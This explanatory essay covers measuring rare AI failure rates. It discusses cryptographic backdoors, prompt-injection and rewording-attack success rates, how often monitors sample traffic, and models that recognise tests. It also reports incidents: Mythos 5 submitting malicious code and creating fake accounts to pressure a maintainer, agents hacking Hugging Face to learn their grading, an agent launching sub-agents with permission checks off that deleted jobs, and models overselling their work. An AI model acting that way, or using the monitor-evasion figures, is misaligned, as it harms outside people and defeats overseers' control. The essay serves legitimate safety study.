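There is a little evidence from trained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* reports progress on trained networks with two layers. Wu and colleagues also used cumulant propagation to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. The calculated average is a smooth function of the weights, so a program can adjust the weights to lower it without running any inputs. The training worked slightly less well than ordinary training. One likely reason is that the estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the weights stop being random once training begins.

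If the approach could be made to work throughout training, a dangerous event that never occurs in the training sample would still contribute to the calculated loss.

The Center bases its hope on what it calls the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that a calculation using a network's structure can do at least as well as sampling. Wu and colleagues extend this to any method of estimation, if the calculation can also use the training history. They call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could predict how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play.

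### Backdoors that no inspection finds

Cryptography shows why the training history matters. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two main ways a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor in a classifier trained for a client. With a secret key, the supplier can alter any input slightly and change the classifier's answer.

One construction adds to the network a hidden check for a digital signature that only the holder of the key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester who can only run the network will find an input that passes the check. Someone who inspects the weights might still recognise the check, as they might recognise SHA-256. If a random input has a $2^{-128}$ chance of passing, a good calculation of that probability would return about $3\times10^{-39}$.

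The other construction applies to simple networks in which one layer has random weights that training doesn't change. The supplier draws these weights from a distribution with a secret pattern in one direction, then trains the rest of the network honestly. If a widely accepted cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient program can distinguish the tampered weights from random ones, even with the complete network and all the training data.

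So any efficient calculation from the weights alone must give practically the same results for the clean network and the tampered one. Average-case estimates can still be accurate, because the two networks behave almost identically on any distribution of inputs that an inspector can sample without the key. Otherwise, sampling would expose the backdoor. For networks with a single hidden layer, cumulant propagation gives the exact average output of both over Gaussian inputs. But the Center wants to tell a harmless model from a dangerous one by comparing extremely small probabilities, such as $10^{-40}$ and $10^{-80}$, and an estimate can be accurate to 30 decimal places without distinguishing them.

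One reply is that ordinary training isn't an adversary. The training program uses a standard random number generator and has no secret key, so it has no obvious way to produce a backdoor of this kind. This reply is strong for accidental failures, such as a chatbot's occasional harmful answer, but it doesn't help a client who downloads a model from an untrustworthy supplier. The Center also mentions that the model itself could be the adversary. A deceptive model might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve eventually. Testers can't write the triggering input because they don't know the solution either.

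The other reply is that the calculation may use everything that went into making the network. The Center concedes that estimating such probabilities accurately is infeasible in general and illustrates its hope with logic puzzles. Take 100 conditions of the form "$a$ or $b$ or $c$", each of which holds for seven-eighths of the possible settings of its variables. If the conditions were independent, the share of settings that satisfy all of them would be

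$$\left(\frac78\right)^{100}\approx 1.6\times10^{-6}.$$

This estimate is the correct average for puzzles chosen at random, although computing the exact share for a particular puzzle may be hopeless. If someone picked the puzzle because it has many solutions, the estimate is far too low, but a record of how they picked it would explain why. Training similarly selects weights for a purpose, and the Center hopes to start with an estimate for random weights and correct it step by step using the information that training used.

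To reveal the tampered weights, such a record would have to show where the random numbers came from. A list of the numbers wouldn't help, because they look genuine. A supplier could instead generate them from a seed that somebody else published, so that anyone could repeat the process and compare the results. AI developers could keep records like this for their own models, but people who download a finished model usually have only the weights. Even with a complete and accurate record, nobody has yet shown how to estimate a language model's failure probability from its training history.

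## What happens to a measured failure rate when inputs change or an attacker chooses them?

A small change in the inputs can raise a failure rate ten-thousandfold. A low measured rate also offers little protection against an attacker, who looks for inputs that cause failures. Two simple bounds limit the rise when the mix of inputs changes by a known amount. These bounds are of little use when a model can distinguish tests from real use, as several models released in 2026 often can.

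### Two bounds for a changed mix of inputs

Suppose testers measured a failure probability $p$ on inputs from a distribution $P$, and the inputs in use come from another distribution, $Q$. If the model and the definition of failure stay the same, the failure probability in use, $q$, satisfies both

$$q\le p+\text{TV}(P,Q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad q\le r\,p,\quad\text{where } r=\max_x\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

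$\text{TV}(P,Q)$ is again the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under $P$ and $Q$. Model failure is one such event, so its probability can rise by at most $\text{TV}(P,Q)$. The density ratio $r$ is the largest factor by which any input has become more common. Each input contributes at most $r$ times as much to the failure probability as before, so the total rises by at most a factor of $r$.

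If the limit is one in a million and the total variation distance is 1%, the first bound becomes 0.010001, about 10,000 times the original limit. For example, a company might add a feature for reading contracts, which then accounts for 1% of queries. If the model fails on every contract, one query in 100 fails. Neither a test without contracts nor a forecast from the riskiest queries in that test could have revealed this. Even if the model fails on only one contract in 1,000, that adds ten failures per million queries.

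The second bound is much better when the same inputs keep arriving in different proportions. If no input becomes more than twice as common, the failure probability at most doubles. With a ratio of 1,000, a limit of one in a million becomes one in 1,000. The failure rate could actually rise that much if all the failures concerned one obscure topic and a news story made it 1,000 times as popular. For the contracts, the ratio is infinite because they never appeared in testing.

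The two bounds can be combined. If only one in 100,000 of the new queries is of a kind that has become more than five times as common, the failure rate is at most $5\times10^{-6}+10^{-5}$, or 15 in a million.

Nobody can calculate either quantity exactly for a chatbot, since most long prompts occur only once. Developers can compare kinds of query instead, but they would need to look through three million queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a new kind that makes up one query in a million. Checking that the inputs haven't changed too much can therefore take as much data as the original test.

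Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, estimate the effect of a shift instead of bounding it. A detector flags unfamiliar images while the system is in use, and they calculate

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-s)\,a_{\text{familiar}}+s\,a_{\text{shifted}},$$

where $s$ is the share of shifted images, corrected for the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector catches 90% of shifted images, wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and flags 13.5% in all. Then $s$ is $(0.135-0.05)/(0.90-0.05)$, or 10%. If accuracy is 95% on familiar images and 60% on shifted ones, the overall figure is 91.5%. Across five datasets, the estimates were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. That is accurate enough to notice a serious decline in a medical imaging system, but even the smaller error is 10,000 times a failure probability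 of one in a million.

### The same request in different words

Even ordinary users change the inputs, because they ask for the same thing in different words. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. They then estimated the per-query failure probability of each version. Rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude, as in this request about spreading xenophobic attitudes:

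| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% | 200,000 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% | 2 million times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% | 2,250 times |

A typical rewording has a smaller effect than these, and picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the effect. But when Angell and colleagues sampled ordinary answers to the riskiest versions, harmful answers appeared sooner, at rates that matched the estimates.

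The average failure rate over wordings can depend almost entirely on the worst wording. If a user picked one of the 26 wordings at random, Phi-4 would give a harmful answer at least 0.7% of the time, even if only the worst one ever failed. That is about 8,000 times the rate for the original wording. A failure probability measured for one wording is therefore poor evidence of how often the model gives harmful answers to the same request worded differently, and a useful guarantee has to cover a distribution of wordings.

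### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker doesn't draw inputs from any fixed distribution, so neither bound helps. Randomized smoothing can protect an image classifier against every change below a certain size, but for chatbots the number of attempts an attacker needs usually matters more in practice. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, the same formula as for pass@k.

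Developers have begun to publish figures of this kind for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, such as a web page. They publish them in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. At a constant 17.8%, the formula gives an 86% chance of at least one success after ten attempts and near certainty after 200. The actual figure by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, which the formula reaches after eight.

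In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, then by the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt.

Later models have done better on some of these tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, had the best result on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) reports that attacks that adapt to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is an average per attempt, the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds at least once in 200 independent attempts could be from 0.41% to 56%. It is 0.41% if attacks always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the rest, and 56% if all scenarios are equally vulnerable. A system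 card therefore needs to report the success rate over many attempts as well as the average per attempt.

### Why the average follows a power law

The formula overestimated success against Opus 4.6 because it treats all targets as equally vulnerable. Let $f(p)$ describe how the success probability per attempt varies between targets. The average share of targets still unbroken after $k$ attempts is

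$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k f(p)\,dp.$$

Each target's chance of surviving $k$ attempts shrinks exponentially, roughly as $e^{-pk}$, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The average across targets shrinks more slowly because the easy targets tend to fail first, leaving the harder ones. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is $1/(k+1)$, so 10% of targets survive nine attempts and 1% survive 99. If every target had a $p$ of 50%, only 0.2% would survive nine.

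More generally, suppose $f(p)$ is proportional to $p^{a-1}$ near zero. Only targets with $p$ below about $1/k$ are likely to survive $k$ attempts, and their share of the total is proportional to $k^{-a}$, so the surviving share shrinks as a power law.

A beta distribution with $a\approx0.29$ matches both figures for Opus 4.6 and predicts that attackers would succeed in 89% of scenarios after 2,000 attempts. But the figures would also fit if 21.4% of the scenarios were immune and attacks on the rest succeeded quickly, in which case the success rate would stay at 78.6%. The two published figures aren't enough to tell whether a target is immune or just takes more attempts. The calculation also assumes that attackers learn nothing from failed attempts, so it may underestimate the success rate of attackers who do.

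### Can a long enough prompt draw out any behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can draw out any behaviour that a language model exhibits with positive probability. They give each sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

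$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

$P_-$ is a badly behaved component with a small weight $\alpha$, and $P_+$ is a well-behaved one. A prompt $s$ changes the weights by Bayes' rule, and the odds of the bad component become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Text that is more typical of the bad component therefore raises its weight. The theorem assumes that, on average, each sentence drawn from $P_-$ multiplies the odds by at least $e^\beta$, averaging on the logarithmic scale. It also assumes that the bad component's expected score stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. Then a prompt exists that brings the whole model's expected score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, with a length in sentences of

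$$\frac1\beta\left(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\ln4\right).$$

With $\alpha$ at one in a billion, $\beta=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about five sentences. Making the bad component another billion times rarer adds only about four more. Generating $n$ answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds $\ln n/\beta$ sentences. Safety instructions at the start of the conversation also add to what the attacker must write, in proportion to the length of the instructions.

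Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract a real bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used the text it generated as the prompt. The original model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, and safety instructions delayed the change by about one sentence. Their estimate of $\beta$ was about five times as high for the chat model as for the version without safety training. If this holds generally, safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from the model's other behaviour. If we ignore the two smaller terms in the formula, a fivefold rise in $\beta$ would cancel the effect of reducing $\alpha$ from one in 100 to one in ten billion.

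However, the theorem applies only if the model has a lasting tendency towards bad output, such as a character it can adopt and then keep up. A positive probability of bad output isn't enough. For example, if a model writes a bad sentence one time in a million, whatever came before, then every bad text has a positive probability, but no prompt can make the next sentence more likely to be bad. This model contains no bad component of the required kind, because the chance of a run of bad sentences falls towards zero as the run gets longer.

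The assumption is somewhat plausible, since language models do adopt characters. It is much less plausible that a bad character would persist under every possible prompt, including an instruction to stop. Other conditions also fit deployed products poorly. The theorem scores only the next sentence, whereas many serious harms need a long and accurate answer. It also assumes that the prompt reaches the model and the answer reaches the user, while a product may block either. Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that control the model while it runs. Their result is a good reason to doubt that making a behaviour rarer removes it, but it doesn't prove that a successful prompt exists for any particular product.

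### Models that recognise tests

The total variation distance also measures how well two distributions can be told apart. Given one input that is equally likely to come from $P$ or $Q$, the best possible guesser is right with probability $(1+\text{TV})/2$. So if a model correctly distinguishes test inputs from real ones 75% of the time under these conditions, the distance is at least 50%, and the first bound can't guarantee a failure probability below 50% in real use.

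A model that recognises tests doesn't necessarily behave differently in them. If it does, passing them provides far less evidence that failures are rare. Suppose a model fails only when it believes the situation is real, and it mistakes 1% of test cases for real ones. Three million tests without a failure then provide only as much evidence as 30,000 would otherwise, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

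A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, showed that a model can also make the opposite mistake. AISI was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was on, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. AISI's incident report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, counts 19 such actions in 122 runs across the models tested.

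In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools and included up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person. Given this evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm someone real. But it continued the attack in every replay that included all 16 pieces. A test made up of questions would therefore have given a far lower failure rate than one made up of tasks.

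They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of a similar kind:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
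| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These rates could be higher or lower because the models recognised a simulation. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often on the real internet. The newer Claude models often suspected a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, and might attack more often if they didn't. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall from 60% to nearly zero reflects better behaviour. GPT-5.5's 0% could also rise in a setting with fewer practical obstacles.

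The problem appears to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity during behaviour tests. They linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card barely estimates how this awareness changes behaviour. Without such an estimate, we can't use the percentage to rule out the worst case, in which all 43% would have been failures in real use, though this is very unlikely because many of the choices may have had nothing to do with harm.

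### Do several safeguards multiply?

Developers don't rely on the model alone. They also filter inputs and outputs, limit how often a user can try, and monitor the system after release. Suppose an attack has to get past three safeguards, $A$, $B$ and $C$, each of which misses 1% of attacks. The chance that all three miss is

$$\Pr(A)\,\Pr(B\mid A)\,\Pr(C\mid A,B),$$

where $\Pr(B\mid A)$ is the chance that $B$ misses an attack that $A$ has already missed. If the misses are independent, the result is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. If all three safeguards miss the same attacks, it is 1%.

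Even a small overlap in what safeguards miss can push their combined miss rate far above the product of their separate rates. If one attack in 1,000 fools all three safeguards, the combined miss rate is at least one in 1,000, even if every other attack is caught. With two safeguards that each miss 1%, a correlation of only 0.1 between their misses raises the combined rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. Attackers increase the overlap because they can keep using any attack that gets through.

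The 2026 incidents are evidence of such overlap. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept the same false justification that misled the model. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company for this reason. Monitors can also depend on the model writing its reasoning down. In a sabotage test that Digital Applied describes from the June system card, a monitor with access to the reasoning missed nothing, but 9.2% of the sabotage went undetected when the model stopped writing its reasoning down.

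Safeguards can still help considerably. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, they reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. On the fitted power-law curve, this matches the effect of independently stopping ten out of every eleven attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The overall reduction is much smaller because an attacker with 200 attempts needs only one to succeed.

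Limiting attackers to about 18 attempts would have the same effect on that curve. Rate limits work best when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. At a one-in-10,000 chance per attempt, cutting 10,000 attempts to 100 lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to 1%. An attacker with 100 accounts has a 63% chance again, unless the developer can link the accounts. A per-user limit also does little against prompt injection on a popular web page, where every visitor's AI agent gives the attacker another attempt.

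Monitoring after release collects data from real use, so the developer doesn't have to assume that a test resembles it. If a monitor independently catches half of all failures, the first one it catches will on average be the second to occur. That may be acceptable for offensive answers, but it is too late if a single failure can do irreversible harm. The failure rate also depends on which cases the developer counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

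| Transcripts counted | Incidents found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 cyber tests with possible internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million with signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 481 million of all kinds | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The lowest rate is the least informative, because most of those transcripts showed no sign that the model could reach the internet. The testers had also deliberately switched off the cyber safeguards, and the configuration error removed the barrier that was supposed to make this safe. Because both protections were missing, multiplying their usual miss rates would have greatly understated the risk.

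## How much of the total harm comes from rare failures?

The share of harm that comes from rare failures depends on how fast severity grows as failures become rarer, and the available data are not enough to determine this. In a large set of coding sessions, the costliest 1% accounted for a fifth of the estimated cost, so more common mistakes caused most of the damage. There are no comparable data on catastrophic harm, and developers describe that risk in words instead of probabilities.

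### Frequency times severity

A failure rate counts every failure equally. The expected harm from $n$ queries also depends on how bad the failures are:

$$\text{expected harm}=n\,p\,\bar h,$$

where $p$ is the failure probability and $\bar h$ the average harm per failure. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 small mistakes a month that cost 10 dollars each, and one serious mistake that costs 50,000 dollars. Its successor makes only 100 small mistakes but two serious ones. The number of failures falls from 1,001 to 102, while the total cost rises from 60,000 to 101,000 dollars. Heavier use can have the same effect. If the failure probability halves while the number of queries triples, expected harm rises by half.

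*Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, 2026), an analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that something like this may already be happening. Recent system cards report that models misbehave less often, yet AI agents caused the most serious misalignment incidents so far in 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got internet access and hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Scheurer and colleagues point out that training and evaluations mostly target common failures that do little harm, so those can become rarer while severe ones continue.

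### When past losses stop being a guide

A distribution of losses has a light tail if the chance of a loss above $x$ shrinks at least exponentially as $x$ grows. It has a heavy tail if that chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The standard heavy-tailed example is the Pareto distribution,

$$\Pr(X>x)=\left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{a}\quad\text{for }x\ge m,$$

where $m$ is the smallest loss and $a$ sets how quickly large losses become rare. With $a=2$, losses above 1,000 dollars are a hundredth as common as losses above 100 dollars. If $a$ is above 1, the mean loss is $am/(a-1)$, and the largest share $q$ of losses carries a share $q^{1-1/a}$ of the expected total.

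| Distribution of losses | Mean, as a multiple of the smallest loss | Carried by the largest 1% | Carried by the largest one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | – | 5.6% | 0.0015% |
| Pareto, $a=2$ | 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Pareto, $a=1.5$ | 3 | 22% | 1% |
| Pareto, $a=1.1$ | 11 | 66% | 28% |

In the last row, 53% of the expected total comes from losses so large that only one in 1,000 reaches that size. Someone who averages 1,000 past losses will therefore usually get a figure far below the true mean. If $a$ is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of past losses keeps rising without converging.

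The largest loss so far is also a poor guide to the next record. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that a new record is at least twice the old one is $2^{-a}$, or 35% for $a=1.5$, however large the old record was. Under an exponential distribution, that chance is about one in 22,000 if the old record is ten times the average loss.

Real losses have a limit, though. A participant in the forum discussion *What's Hard About Long Tails?* objects that an insurer can't lose more than the value of every building it covers, perhaps 10 billion dollars. Such a ceiling makes the mean finite, but past losses may still not be enough to estimate it. If $a=1$ and losses range from one dollar to that ceiling, the mean is about 24 dollars, but a sample whose largest loss is around 1,000 dollars would average only about 8.

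### The cost of mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions

Scheurer and colleagues looked for this pattern in Apollo's own coding-agent sessions. They estimated the cost of the agents' mistakes in 25,400 sessions and ranked the sessions by that cost. The top 10% accounted for 57% of the total. The top 1%, or 254 sessions, accounted for 20%, so their average cost was about 20 times the overall average. The other 99% of sessions accounted for the remaining 80%.

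A Pareto distribution and a cutoff Pareto both fitted the costs much better than an exponential did. The cutoff Pareto follows the Pareto up to a certain size and then drops much faster, so its tail is light. With 10,000 times more sessions, or 254 million, the most expensive session would typically cost about $10,000 under the cutoff Pareto and $760,000 under the Pareto.

We can't yet tell from the data which of the two curves is right, because they differ mainly at costs that almost no session reached. A cutoff can be built by multiplying the Pareto probability by $e^{-x/c}$, where $c$ is the cost at which the drop sets in. This lowers the probability by only 10% at a tenth of $c$, but by a factor of 22,000 at ten times $c$. Only about 25 of Apollo's sessions are in the top 0.1%, and a count of 25 typically varies by five in either direction by chance. If one curve predicts 25 sessions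 above some cost and the other predicts 18, the observed count will often be compatible with both. The costs are also estimates, so a few misjudged sessions near the top could change which curve fits better. Extreme-value forecasts of the riskiest query have a similar weakness, because they also extend a fitted curve beyond the data.

Even on the heavier curve, the rarest sessions may not account for much of the total. A Pareto with $a\approx1.8$ that covers the costliest third of sessions, with negligible costs in the rest, reproduces both of Apollo's published shares. On that curve, the costliest one in a million sessions would account for about 0.3% of the expected cost. This is a rough reconstruction from two numbers, and Apollo's fitted curve may differ. But it suggests that rare events would dominate only if the true tail is much heavier than in these sessions, or if agents can do a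 kind of harm that the sessions didn't include, such as an attack on another company. The second possibility is more worrying, because more data on ordinary coding mistakes wouldn't reveal it.

### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) deals with harm that has no record of past losses. One section covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings", in which a model deliberately undermines an organisation from within, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying its own weights to outside computers. The section excludes honest mistakes. It assesses Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal system called Model 2.

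Anthropic writes this risk as a sum over three kinds of misalignment:

$$\text{risk}=\sum_{j}\Pr(j)\times(\text{expected harm if }j\text{ occurs})\times(\text{share of that harm not prevented}).$$

The first kind is misalignment that Anthropic already knows about. The second is unknown and pervasive, meaning it affects a broad range of inputs and should show up in training or tests. The third is unknown and context-dependent, and appears under conditions narrow enough that tests could plausibly miss it.

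None of the section's eight main claims gives a number for any of these terms. Severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is "low". If "very unlikely" could mean anything from one in 20 to one in 2,000, the risk is uncertain by a factor of 100 from that term alone. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that reviews the document from a security perspective, Anthropic thinks its arguments probably still support "very low".

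The evidence against pervasive misalignment comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Against rarer misbehaviour, Anthropic relies more on monitoring. It argues that a model would usually have to try many times before it caused a catastrophe, and that a monitor would catch at least one attempt. How well this works depends on how much traffic the monitors check. The security post lists the shares for Anthropic's internal traffic, from which one can calculate how many attempts a model must make before there is a 95% chance that the monitor checks at least one:

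| Internal traffic | Share checked | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | about 15,000 |

This assumes independent sampling and a monitor that recognises every attempt it checks. Monitoring at these rates can be good evidence that a model doesn't do something frequently, but weak evidence that it didn't do it once. All the cyber incidents behind the higher rating occurred in traffic checked at 0.2%, according to the same post. In another case, an employee outside the monitoring system gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic learned of this from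 the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its arguments support the rating but couldn't check the transcripts and experiments behind them. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

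METR had tested one part of that evidence directly. According to the security post, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system earlier in the year and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. METR also had much better access for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

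The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also accepts a rating of "low" but finds several of the arguments for it weak. One objection is that the narrow condition for misbehaviour could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, in which case tests would miss the misbehaviour. Anthropic also argues that each of eight specific routes to catastrophe is unlikely or preventable, and Mowshowitz objects that the routes a developer has prepared for aren't representative of the ones it hasn't thought of. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

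### Failure rates in law

The main AI laws don't require developers to replace these words with numbers. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy in high-risk systems, and its rules for the most capable general-purpose models require developers to assess and reduce serious risks without setting a maximum probability. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the harm from a single incident, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but it doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, prescribes procedures instead of failure rates.

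The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles comes closer. It suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, although manufacturers may justify a different measure. By the rule of three, showing that a vehicle meets that rate would require 30 million hours without a death. Regulators can propose such a figure for cars because they know how often human drivers kill people, whereas a chatbot has no equally obvious baseline.

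### Mostly well-behaved models or consistently bad aims

People who worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, also disagree about whether more of it comes from what Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment or from pervasive misalignment. In the discussion *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), Rohan Subramani gives a 90% probability that today's AI systems try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, Subramani gives an 80% probability that early superintelligent systems will too, so the probability of both is 72%. Subramani also believes that even if every system were like this, the existential risk from misalignment would exceed 10% because of the tiny minority of inputs on which they misbehave.

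Heavy use gives this view some support. ChatGPT received 2.6 billion messages a day in 2025, and at that volume a failure on one input in a billion would occur two or three times a day. But a catastrophe would probably require a long series of harmful actions that nobody stops, rather than a single failure.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently hold large-scale unintended goals, and that rare lapses matter mainly because they make such systems more likely to arise. For example, a model that behaves well almost all the time might sabotage the training of its successor once. If rare lapses multiply the risk by $k$, eliminating them would remove a share $1-1/k$ of the risk, which is more than half only if $k$ is above 2. Cotton-Barratt guesses, without confidence, that $k$ is below 2.

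Others doubt that good behaviour on most inputs reveals much about a system's aims. Daniel Kokotajlo asks whether Subramani's first claim would also be true of human slaves, who may do what they are told on nearly every task while wanting something quite different. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

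Even the claim about current models is disputed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes problems such as models overselling their work. Its examples come from difficult, hard-to-check tasks, often with agents running unsupervised for long periods, and the post acknowledges that such use makes misbehaviour more common and more visible. Both sides could be right about different input distributions. As more work moves to long, unsupervised tasks, the rate of misbehaviour on those tasks will matter more than the rate across all conversations.

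The 2026 incidents look more like narrow lapses than the pursuit of a consistent hidden aim. Anthropic found that in the four break-ins during misconfigured tests, the models never stopped trying to solve the assigned exercise, sometimes tried to end the task, and never concealed evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan think the year's incidents support their view that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while its harm is still small and the agents are still bad at hiding it. That is a good reason to expect warnings, but it doesn't limit the size of the next incident, because when harm is heavy-tailed, a new worst incident can easily be several times as harmful as the previous one. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.
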